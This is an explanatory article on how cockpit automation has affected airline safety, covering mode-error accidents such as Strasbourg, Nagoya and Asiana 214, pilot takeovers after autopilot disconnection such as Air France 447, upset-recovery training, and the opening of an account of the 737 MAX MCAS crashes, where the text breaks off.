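In 2001 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, at least in simulators. The reviewers couldn't establish whether it made flying safer, and their update five years later left that question open. Some military and helicopter operators reported fewer accidents after introducing the training, but these were before-and-after comparisons, often at organisations that were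 changing other things too.

The training may work, but an airline that has one fatal accident every 20 years can't measure a 30% improvement, and regulators eventually required the training everywhere, which left no untrained group to compare. So nobody can subtract the effect of training from the fall in accidents and credit automation with the rest.

Comparing airlines that fly similar aircraft under different regulators could provide another test, because the cockpits would be similar but the oversight would differ. No study seems to have done this cleanly. The closest evidence comes from the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the weakest group were more than 30 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the strongest.

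Many airlines in all three groups fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so cockpit technology alone can't easily explain a gap this large. But the gap reflects more than differences in oversight. The weakest group also has older aircraft and worse airports, and sorting countries by their safety record creates some of the gap by itself. The weakest group's deaths also include those from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which new automation played a central part.

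### Automation that warns, limits or flies

The evidence is strongest for automation that gives warnings. It is clear how terrain warnings prevent accidents, they were installed in old and new aircraft by a fixed date, and the accidents they are meant to prevent fell much faster than others. A warning also leaves the crew in control, so a false one usually does little harm as long as crews keep taking the real ones seriously. It is equally clear how collision avoidance systems prevent accidents, but there are far fewer accidents to judge them by.

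The evidence is moderately strong for automation that limits what the pilot can do. Generation 4 aircraft had a 91% lower rate of loss-of-control accidents than generation 3, but only a 60% lower rate of runway excursions. The larger drop was in loss of control, which envelope protection is designed to prevent. If stronger airlines or better training explained the whole improvement, the two rates should have fallen by more similar amounts.

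This evidence is less convincing than the terrain case because airlines couldn't add envelope protection to an existing jet; it always came with a new aircraft. A closer comparison would match Airbus A320s with Boeing 737s of the same age, flown by similar airlines on similar routes. Even that would compare two whole designs, and fatal accidents are now so rare that getting a clear result might take decades.

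The evidence that automation reduced accidents is weakest for the systems that fly the aircraft, such as autopilots, autothrottles and flight management systems, even though these do the most work. Every generation of airliner had some of them, so there is no group without them for comparison. The 87% drop in terrain accidents between generations 2 and 3 fits the idea that better navigation helped, but it also reflects terrain warnings and two decades of other changes.

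Airlines also used some of the benefit of automation to cut costs. Many generation 1 and 2 jets needed a flight engineer to watch the engines and other systems, but from the 1980s automation let manufacturers design large airliners for two pilots. If automation made the work easier and the smaller crew made it harder, the accident rate reflects only the net effect.

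## How did confusion between pilots and automation cause accidents?

Flight automation introduced a new cause of crashes. In a mode error, a pilot acts as if the automation is in one mode when it is in another, so a dial setting or push on the controls has an effect the pilot didn't intend.

A pilot may select the wrong mode, or the mode may change by itself, as when an autopilot reaches its target altitude and switches from climbing to holding level. The cockpit typically shows the new mode as a few letters at the top of the main flight display. If the crew miss the letters, they keep expecting the aircraft to behave as it would in the mode they think is active. The aircraft then drifts away from the path they expect, and they have to notice this from the speed, altitude or descent rate in time to correct it.

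An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. A mode error can lead to one only if the crew notice that something is wrong. In two of the three accidents described here, the crew noticed too late or not at all.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate.

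The A320's autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed. A button switched between the two modes, but they shared one knob for setting the target and one window for displaying it. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the window showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees in his approach briefing. If he dialled in that number with the autopilot still in vertical-speed mode, the aircraft would have descended as it did.

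The French investigators could not prove that this happened, because no recorder captured what the window displayed. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) calls a mix-up of modes or a wrongly entered value "quite probable". It calls a fault in the button or the transmission of the number "very improbable", but does not rule it out.

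The investigators also examined why neither pilot noticed the steep descent for most of a minute. Both were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. Air traffic control had brought them in to the left of the approach path, and both concentrated on lining up with the runway. Within 20 seconds of getting final clearance, the captain called for flaps, changed heading, started the descent and called for the landing gear. The pilots skipped many of the airline's required callouts, including a check of height against distance.

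The display did little to draw the pilots' attention back to the descent. It showed the active mode but not the selected descent value, even though Airbus taught pilots to confirm their settings there. The aircraft was accurately following the wrong target, so the flight director's bars were centred, which normally means that all is well. The descent-rate needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that the pilots had to read two digits and notice an amber colour. Twenty-eight seconds before impact the captain extended the airbrakes, so he had evidently seen on the same display that the aircraft was too fast, but he did not react to the descent that was making it accelerate.

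The A320 had no ground proximity warning system. France did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced too many false alarms.

Other crews had made the same mistake and survived. Gawron lists an A320 that almost landed three miles short of Gatwick in 1988 because it was in vertical-speed mode, and another that descended too low at San Diego in 1990 after its pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. At least one airline had banned its crews from using the angle mode. But the Commission of Investigation found that neither the manufacturer, the certification authorities nor other airlines had ever learned of very similar events.

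### Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R stalled and crashed while trying to land at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes what happened. The first officer was flying by hand at about 1,000 feet when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode. Instead, the first officer engaged the autopilot, which went into the same mode, and kept pushing the control column forward to get back down to the approach path.

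Two surfaces at the tail, the elevators and the stabiliser, raise or lower the nose. The control column moves the elevators. The stabiliser, which has about three times their area, normally adjusts slowly so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. As the first officer pushed, the elevators moved to lower the nose, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise it. The stabiliser reached its limit within about 30 seconds.

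In most modes, pushing the control column with a force of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had made an exception for the landing and go-around modes, in which the pilot could override the autopilot to move the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. The manual warned that this could be hazardous. The trim switches on the column, which normally move the stabiliser, had no effect while the autopilot was on, and the sound that could have alerted the crew to the stabiliser's movement was also disabled. The trim wheels beside the pilots turned, but the cockpit was dark and the wheels were outside their forward view.

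When the autopilot disconnected at about 700 feet, the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, its stall protection automatically added thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the extra thrust pushed the nose up, which made the problem worse. The captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position, couldn't get the nose down, and decided to climb away after all. With more thrust, the nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

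Unlike the crew at Strasbourg, this crew could feel that something was wrong, because the control column strongly resisted them. But they couldn't tell from the resistance what was causing it, and their natural response, to keep pushing, was harmful because the longer they pushed, the further the autopilot moved the stabiliser against them.

Airbus knew about the problem. A300 crews had fought the autopilot in a similar way in 1985 and at Helsinki in 1989, and an A310 went through several extreme pitch oscillations at Moscow in 1991. In June 1993 Airbus published a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to wait until the computers needed other maintenance. Most of the struggle at Nagoya happened above 400 feet, so the modification would probably have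 ended it early.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, lists the missing modification among 12 factors. Another was the design of the lever, which a pilot could trigger during normal use of the throttles. The crew also understood the override poorly, and Airbus' unclear manual had contributed to this.

### San Francisco, 2013

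On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change, which makes the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude the crew has set. They had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called hold, in which it does not control speed.

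Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the case, explains that Boeing created hold mode as a convenience. In older models, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to briefly adjust the thrust, whereas in hold mode they can adjust it by hand with the autothrottle still on. But this means the autothrottle can be on without maintaining the aircraft's speed.

The pilot flying didn't announce that he had changed modes, and his colleague was probably busy waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps. The NTSB found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the autothrottle's change to hold mode. The aircraft kept slowing with its engines at idle, and the crew tried too late to climb away. AIN's *Asiana 214* adds that switching off both flight directors at once, as the airline's procedures required, would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed.

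The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor their speed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also found that the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, had made a mode error more likely.

People disagree about whether accidents like these should count against automation. As far as investigators could tell, the equipment worked as designed in all three accidents. Pilots must watch their speed and descent rate in any aircraft, and three pilots failed to do so at San Francisco. But a pilot who sets the thrust by hand knows that nothing else is controlling the speed. The Asiana crew had an autothrottle that usually controlled it, which gave them a reason to look elsewhere. This accident seems to have required both the crew's poor monitoring and the design of the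 automation.

### The FAA reviews of 1996 and 2013

Nagoya and other accidents led the FAA to review how crews interact with cockpit automation. Its Human Factors Team published the results in 1996, and Gawron summarises them. Incorrect settings played a part in 28% of the accident, incident and pilot reports the team analysed, and improper use of systems in 15%. Lack of mode awareness appeared in only 6%, but the team suspected that this figure was too low, because pilots can't easily report what they didn't notice.

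The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) followed up on the 1996 review. The working group's members came from the FAA, airlines, a pilots' union, universities and manufacturers, including Airbus and Boeing. They reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents that had happened since the 1996 review and had final reports by July 2009. They also read 734 confidential reports that pilots and other aviation staff filed from 2001 to 2007, and used data from 9,155 ordinary flights that trained observers had watched from the cockpit.

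The group recorded which problems the investigators had identified in each accident. One accident could have several:

| Problem | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Manual handling errors | over 60% |
| Poor crew coordination | over 60% |
| Pilots out of the control loop, and so not ready to take over | over 50% |
| Mode selection errors | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automation | about a quarter |
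| Aircraft malfunctions | 15% |

Manual handling errors were more than twice as common as mode selection errors. In some accidents with handling errors, the pilot handled the aircraft badly after the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected. The categories overlap, since the group counted mismanaging the autothrottle as a manual handling error.

Malfunctions were less common still, although observers recorded them on 20% of ordinary flights. Crews usually dealt with them successfully.

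### Did mode errors become more common?

These figures can't show whether mode errors became more or less common. The group chose the 26 accidents because they involved the systems that control the flight path, and it warned in its report that the figures do not represent how often problems occurred in all accidents. Boeing listed 36 accidents in 2025 alone, so the group's 13-year period probably included several hundred. The 27% is seven accidents, which might be only 1% or 2% of that total.

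The 6% in 1996 and the 27% in 2013 are also not comparable, so they don't show that mode errors more than quadrupled. The 1996 figure is for lack of awareness in a mixture of reports, most of them about events that did no damage, while the 2013 figure is for selection errors in accidents. With only 26 accidents, a single case also changes the 2013 figure by almost four percentage points.

Nobody knows whether the share of accidents involving mode error rose, because there doesn't appear to be a published study that measures it reliably. Researchers would need to apply one definition of mode error to every accident over several decades, including those that don't seem to involve automation. They would also have to allow for changes in investigation, because an investigator in 1975 had far less recorded data about cockpit settings than one in 2015.

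The rate of fatal accidents involving mode errors probably fell between 2005 and 2025. The overall fatal accident rate fell by more than three-quarters, so the share involving mode errors would have had to more than quadruple for their rate to stay the same. That is possible if such accidents were rare to begin with, but the kinds of accident that happened at Strasbourg (controlled flight into terrain) and Nagoya (loss of control) have both become much less frequent.

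### How often automation surprises pilots

Automation surprises are more common than accidents. In a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots published in 2017, Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts found that pilots experienced about three surprises a year on average. Fewer than one in ten of the cases the researchers examined led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude, and serious consequences were rare.

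If those pilots are typical, the world's airline crews have hundreds of thousands of surprises a year, but there are only a handful of fatal accidents from all causes. The odd behaviour is almost always harmless, or a pilot notices and corrects it. But a survey can only count surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, and the Strasbourg crew probably hadn't noticed anything odd 30 seconds before the crash.

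In a 2011 Boeing survey of pilots around the world, cited by the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 61% reported repeated difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system in their first six months on their current aircraft, and only 25% said they had been adequately prepared. Most said they needed three months to a year of airline flying to become comfortable with the system. Pilots wanted better training on several topics, including automation surprises.

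### Did the fixes work?

Within a month of the Strasbourg accident, the French regulator warned airlines about confusing the two modes. Airbus later added two zeros to the vertical-speed display, so that "-33" became "-3300". The A320 now also shows the selected descent value on the main flight display, as the Commission of Investigation recommended.

After Nagoya, France made the autopilot modification mandatory and gave airlines two years to install it. The FAA allowed 60 days. China Airlines, which had put the work off before the accident, finished it within five months.

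These changes probably worked, because they acted directly on the cause. A pilot is much less likely to mistake "-3300" for an angle, and an autopilot that disconnects can't keep moving the stabiliser. But each change fixed only one source of confusion, and none prevented confusion on a Boeing 777 whose autothrottle was in hold. Designers also still face the underlying choices. Wang's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* lists, among its questions for autopilot developers, whether it is safer for a pilot to override an engaged system or to disengage it.

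Airlines also used training and procedures to deal with mode confusion more generally. Many put more emphasis on mode awareness, and some made pilots call out every mode change. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group judged that these measures and the newer displays were "only partially successful". Mode errors kept appearing in accidents and in airlines' own safety reports. But the group had no comparable rate of mode errors from before the changes, so it couldn't say how much the changes had helped.

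The observed flights partly explain why callouts weren't enough. The group had accounts of more than 2,200 flights on which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as either outstanding or poor to marginal. Trouble with modes contributed to over 40% of the low ratings during climb, descent and landing. Some crews became confused even though they had announced and cross-checked their modes correctly. The crews that avoided confusion had discussed what the automation would do next, in more depth than the procedures required.

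That fits what happened at San Francisco. Calling out "hold" would have helped only if someone in the cockpit knew that the autothrottle would then stop controlling speed. Several airlines also told the group that they had overemphasized modes, and that the labels were distracting pilots from where the aircraft was going.

Another weakness of cross-checking is that it seldom seems to matter. Observers found that when crews failed to check a setting properly, the mistake rarely affected the flight path, because the systems and their data were so reliable. A pilot who skips a check under time pressure therefore almost never sees a bad result, and the habit can spread. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

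Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission had similarly concluded in 1996 that there is a limit to how well routine training can prepare a crew for such situations, and it added that designers should allow for how people think under stress. The 2013 group also recommended better training in the short term, and fewer and simpler modes with clearer feedback in the long term. The group doubted that comprehensive changes to existing cockpits were realistic, and airliners stay in service for decades, so simpler modes will take much longer to arrive than better training.

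## Why do crews lose control after the autopilot disconnects?

Automation can also cause trouble by stopping. A takeover is the moment when a person must resume a task that automation was doing. On an airliner, a takeover may come at night, in cloud, after the pilots have barely touched the controls for hours. Crews handle nearly all takeovers safely, but a few have lost control of aircraft that could still fly normally.

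### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders. Investigators from the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, then worked out what happened almost second by second and published their findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

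An airliner measures its speed with Pitot tubes, which face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle reading. They reject a reading that strays too far from the others, and if the remaining two then disagree, they reject those as well. This method works when one tube is faulty, but that night ice crystals probably blocked all three within seconds. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several units or safeguards at once or causes them to give false information.

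The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had a reliable speed. The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", which lacks the envelope protection that prevents a stall. The captain had left for a rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were at the controls.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet. The co-pilot in the right seat takes over and pulls the nose up. |
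| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds for a second, and again briefly three seconds later. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling. |
| about 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops. |
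| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

In the first ten seconds or so, the pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, faster than its engines could sustain at that height, so it lost speed. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, gets too large. In cruise, the A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning. The BEA's simulation showed that if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have gradually rolled to one side but barely changed altitude.

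The BEA found the pilot's first pull fairly easy to explain. He was startled, and the aircraft had begun to roll. His display also showed a false altitude loss of about 330 feet, because the computers use the measured speed to correct the altitude reading, and the blocked tubes had made that speed wrong. He may have been trying to regain the lost height.

It is harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The list of warnings on the cockpit screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Pilots had also learned to associate the shaking called buffet with both overspeed and a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

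The flight director may also have misled him. Its guidance bars disappeared when the airspeed readings disagreed and returned whenever two of them matched. The bars came back in vertical-speed mode, at first with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode.

The crew's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems and then set a known nose angle and thrust. Neither pilot called for it, although both had noticed the speed problem within about ten seconds. The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect blocked tubes, but the screen listed only the consequences of the blockage, such as the loss of the autopilot. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

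The aircraft also gave the pilot less physical feedback than usual. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the aircraft slows towards a stall. The A330 in alternate law adjusts its own trim, so it can slow into a stall without the pilot pulling any harder.

Crews lose control largely because of how autopilots work. The autopilot disconnects when its data fail, so the pilot takes over with the same bad data. The failure also removes the protection that would have caught a wrong control input. A pilot who has been watching the autopilot also has no recent feel for how the aircraft responds.

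Keeping the autopilot on would also have risks. The BEA studied 13 similar failures on other A330s and A340s. In two of them, an autopilot came back on while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong, so it could have moved the controls in ways that didn't suit the aircraft's real speed.

### Why the stall warning stopped and restarted

The A330's stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. If all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops. The designers wanted to avoid false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors to work properly.

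An A330 in normal flight never gets as slow as 60 knots. But Flight 447 was falling with its wings at more than 40 degrees to the airflow, and at that angle the Pitot tubes measure far too little pressure. So the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped, even though the stall was deeper than before.

When the pilot pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased and the measured speed rose, so the stall warning started again. It stopped when he pulled up. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and at least twice he responded by pulling up. To someone who didn't know the 60-knot rule, it would have seemed that pushing the nose down caused the stall and pulling up ended it.

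The on-and-off warning can't have caused the accident, because the crew had already failed to react when the warning sounded correctly and continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned, though the intermittent warning made it harder for him to understand what was happening.

An earlier effect of the bad data may have mattered more. The angle that triggers the warning depends on the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound. When ice made the measured Mach number too low, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, which cut the first warnings short. With correct data, the second warning would have lasted about two seconds longer and another would have followed at 2:10:17. The crew heard only two fragments, and the co-pilot who wasn't flying asked, "What is that?" Lowering the nose would still have been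 easy at that point.

### Other crews kept control

The autopilot disconnected in all 13 similar failures, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Valid speed readings were lost for at most three minutes and 20 seconds at a time. All 13 crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning, altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

If these 13 and Flight 447 were the only such failures, crews lost control in one of 14, or 7%. The true proportion was lower, because the BEA left out several known events for lack of data, and crews don't report every event.

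But the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, and four didn't correctly identify the problem. The 13 crews mostly kept control by holding the nose roughly where it was, or by descending gently, until the ice cleared. In reports from a wider group of 17 events, many crews said they had thought the stall warning didn't fit the situation.

One other crew came closer to disaster in November 2003. When the autopilot disconnected on an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled up, and the stall warning sounded several times. They then pushed down so hard that people and objects on board would briefly have been weightless or lifted upwards, though the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The Flight 447 pilot was therefore not the only one to pull up when startled, but the TAM pilots responded to the stall warning.

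Airbus had learned of 16 of these incidents between February 2005 and March 2009. It classed the failure as "major", a rating that assumed trained crews would follow the procedure. The European regulator agreed, and in March 2009 it decided not to make airlines replace the Pitot tubes. Because every flight had ended safely, nobody noticed that crews weren't using the procedure. Air France had begun replacing the tubes voluntarily and modified its first aircraft on May 30, two days before the accident.

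In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the crash, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both and fined each the maximum €225,000. According to Airways, the appeal court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on icing and pilot training. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions, and Newsday (2026) reported that both companies said they would appeal.

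### Colgan, AirAsia and Sriwijaya

Three other accidents help to separate the parts of the mechanism, because each lacks at least one of them.

| Flight | Airspeed data | Envelope protection | Aircraft at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Wrong for up to a minute | Lost | Steady in cruise |
| Colgan Air 3407 | Correct | Not fitted | Close to a stall |
| AirAsia 8501 | Correct | Lost | Steady in cruise |
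| Sriwijaya Air 182 | Correct | Not fitted | Uneven thrust |

Colgan Air 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, on February 12, 2009. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground, according to NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach*. FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400* explains that the aircraft had been too high and too fast, so the crew slowed it down. They then let it get too slow. This activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and the autopilot disconnected.

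The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and the aircraft stalled. The speed display had been correct, and a red and black bar on it showed the speed at which the stick shaker would activate. Defense Daily reports that the contributing factors listed by the NTSB included the crew's failure to notice this bar, their breaches of the rule against unrelated conversation, and the airline's inadequate procedures.

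In the Colgan crash, the autopilot disconnected mostly because of poor monitoring. The NTSB judged that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but couldn't say how much it contributed. Still, the captain's reaction shows that a startled pilot can make the wrong control input even when every instrument is reading correctly.

AirAsia 8501 resembles Air France 447 more closely. On December 28, 2014, the Airbus A320 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint had caused repeated faults in the system that limits how far the rudder can move. AIN (2015) reports that the aircraft's maintenance records showed 23 problems with this system during 2014.

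The crew of AirAsia QZ8501 received four warnings about the same fault in 14 minutes. After the fourth, someone pulled a circuit breaker to reset the system, which was not the recommended procedure, according to FLYING's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*. This disconnected the autopilot and removed the envelope protection. The Jakarta Post (2015) reported that nobody touched the controls for nine seconds, and the aircraft rolled to 54 degrees.

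The first officer then pulled back, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. The captain had told him to "pull down", which AVweb's *Air Asia Report* says he misunderstood. Both pilots then moved their sidesticks in conflicting directions. An Airbus pilot can't easily see or feel what the other pilot is doing with the stick, which also made it harder for the co-pilot on Flight 447 to notice his colleague's inputs.

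Better maintenance would probably have prevented the AirAsia accident, since the crew wouldn't have had a warning to clear. But poor maintenance can't explain why they lost control of an aircraft with working speed sensors. The abrupt takeover and the lost protection explain that better.

Sriwijaya Air 182 fits least well, because part of the automation stayed on too long. On January 9, 2021, the Boeing 737-500 was climbing out of Jakarta when the autothrottle tried to reduce power. The left throttle lever moved back but the right one didn't, and the uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the left. A monitor should have disconnected the autothrottle, but FlightGlobal reports that investigators think an incorrect signal from the spoilers (panels on top of the wing) prevented this.

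The imbalance built up while the autopilot was still flying the aircraft. Schroeder (2021), an FAA specialist giving his personal view, says the autopilot disconnected at about 10,000 feet, the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees to the left, and the autothrottle disconnected only after that. All 62 people on board died. The two pilots had about 18,000 and 5,000 flying hours, so general inexperience is a poor explanation.

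The Jakarta Post (2022) reports that autothrottle problems had been recorded 65 times before the accident. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* reports that investigators also blamed overreliance on automation and the pilots' belief that they were turning right, as they had commanded. An earlier disconnection with a clear warning would probably have given the pilots a better chance.

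These cases suggest that bad data made the takeover on Flight 447 harder, but that crews can lose control without it. In all four accidents, pilots had to act suddenly in a situation they had misread or hadn't been following. Each accident also had other causes, and the four can't show how often this happens because they were chosen for ending badly, but they fit what researchers have found in simulators.

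### Surprise in the simulator

In a study published in 2013, Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Each pilot faced three emergencies that airlines regularly train for, including a stall. The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they usually do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

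In 2017, Annemarie Landman and her colleagues tested the effect of surprise more directly. They had 20 airline pilots practise stall recovery in a simulator, then gave each pilot one stall they expected and one they didn't. Despite the practice, the pilots followed the recovery steps less well when the stall surprised them.

These studies are small, and they probably understate the effect. Pilots in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong and that they can't die, so a real emergency should surprise them more. The same pilots faced both conditions, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the results.

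The experiments help explain why training didn't save Flight 447. Both co-pilots had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise was at low altitude, they knew the scenario, and it didn't produce the stream of messages they later faced. Their stall practice had also been at low altitude, years earlier, and they knew the warning was coming. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

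### Upset-recovery training

Upset-recovery training teaches pilots to recognise and recover from an upset, which is an unintended and dangerous attitude or speed, such as a steep bank or a stall. In a stall, the pilot must first lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack, even if the aircraft loses height. Older training usually stopped at the first stall warning and often rewarded pilots for losing as little altitude as possible, which encouraged them to add power and hold the nose up. On Flight 447, the pilot selected full thrust and held the nose high, and the BEA suggested he may have been using a technique meant for low altitude.

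After the Colgan accident, the US Congress told the FAA to require better training. The FAA issued its rule in 2013 and gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in simulators for full stalls and other upsets. ICAO adopted standards in 2014, and European airlines had to include the training from 2016. The BEA had also asked for regular exercises in stall recovery, including at high altitude. Indonesia now requires upset training for all airline pilots.

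Simulators first had to become more realistic. The BEA could simulate Flight 447 only until 2:10:54, three seconds after the continuous stall warning began, because the aircraft then left the range that flight tests had covered. A training simulator built on the same data could have taught pilots the wrong feel for a full stall. The FAA set new standards for simulated stalls in 2016.

Some evidence suggests that the training improves pilots' skills. In a 2002 study for NASA, Gawron compared five groups of eight new airline pilots, with different upset training and aerobatic experience, in a jet that could imitate upsets in flight. All 40 recovered from an upset caused by wind shear, which airline training already covered. But few knew how to use bank to lower a nose that was too high, and they recovered poorly from stalls caused by ice. This suggests that pilots learn to handle the particular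 upsets they practise and don't easily apply what they learned to other upsets.

Varied practice may help pilots handle surprises. In a 2018 experiment by Landman and colleagues, two groups of ten pilots practised handling control problems, one in a predictable order and the other with more varied and unpredictable scenarios. The second group did better in a later surprise test.

As with crew resource management, nobody has shown that upset training reduces accidents. Fatal accidents are too rare to show an effect, and the loss-of-control rate was already falling when the rules were introduced. Requiring the training also does little to ensure that it is good. Schroeder notes that Sriwijaya's operations manual called for upset training every 24 months, but investigators judged the airline's training inadequate.

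### No fatal cases on the newest jets in a decade

Generation 4 jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the ten years to 2025, which is the strongest evidence against treating these accidents as a growing danger. Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 both used jets of this generation.

The AirAsia crash happened just a year before the ten-year window opened. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, generation 4 jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, roughly 160 million of them in the last decade. The earlier 133 million or so included at least these two fatal losses of control. If the rate had stayed the same, we would expect about 2.4 in the last decade, and the chance of none would be 9%. The risk therefore probably fell, but luck could explain the difference.

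If the risk did fall, several changes could explain it. After Flight 447, the European regulator required airlines to replace the type of Pitot tube used on that aircraft, which should have made this kind of takeover rarer. Pilots also learned from the accident, and upset training spread. These effects can't be separated using the accident counts, which don't include how often autopilots disconnected or how well crews coped afterwards.

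## What happens when automatic controls act on wrong data?

On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected when its speed data failed. Automation can also keep working and move the controls based on false data. The crew then has to recognise the error and stop the automation, sometimes while it counteracts their inputs. This happened in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and in several upsets that crews survived.

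### The 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, they produce extra lift ahead of the wing, which tends to push the nose up further. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack got too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

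On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a second-hand sensor that was wrong by about 21 degrees. The aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before, and Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes what happened on both flights. The captain's stick shaker immediately gave a false stall warning, and airspeed and altitude warnings appeared. When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

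The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released them because the sensor reading was still too high. The captain of Flight 610 countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

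Pilots could stop MCAS for good by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches between their seats. The previous day's crew had done this and completed their flight, but they had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat. Neither crew knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and training.

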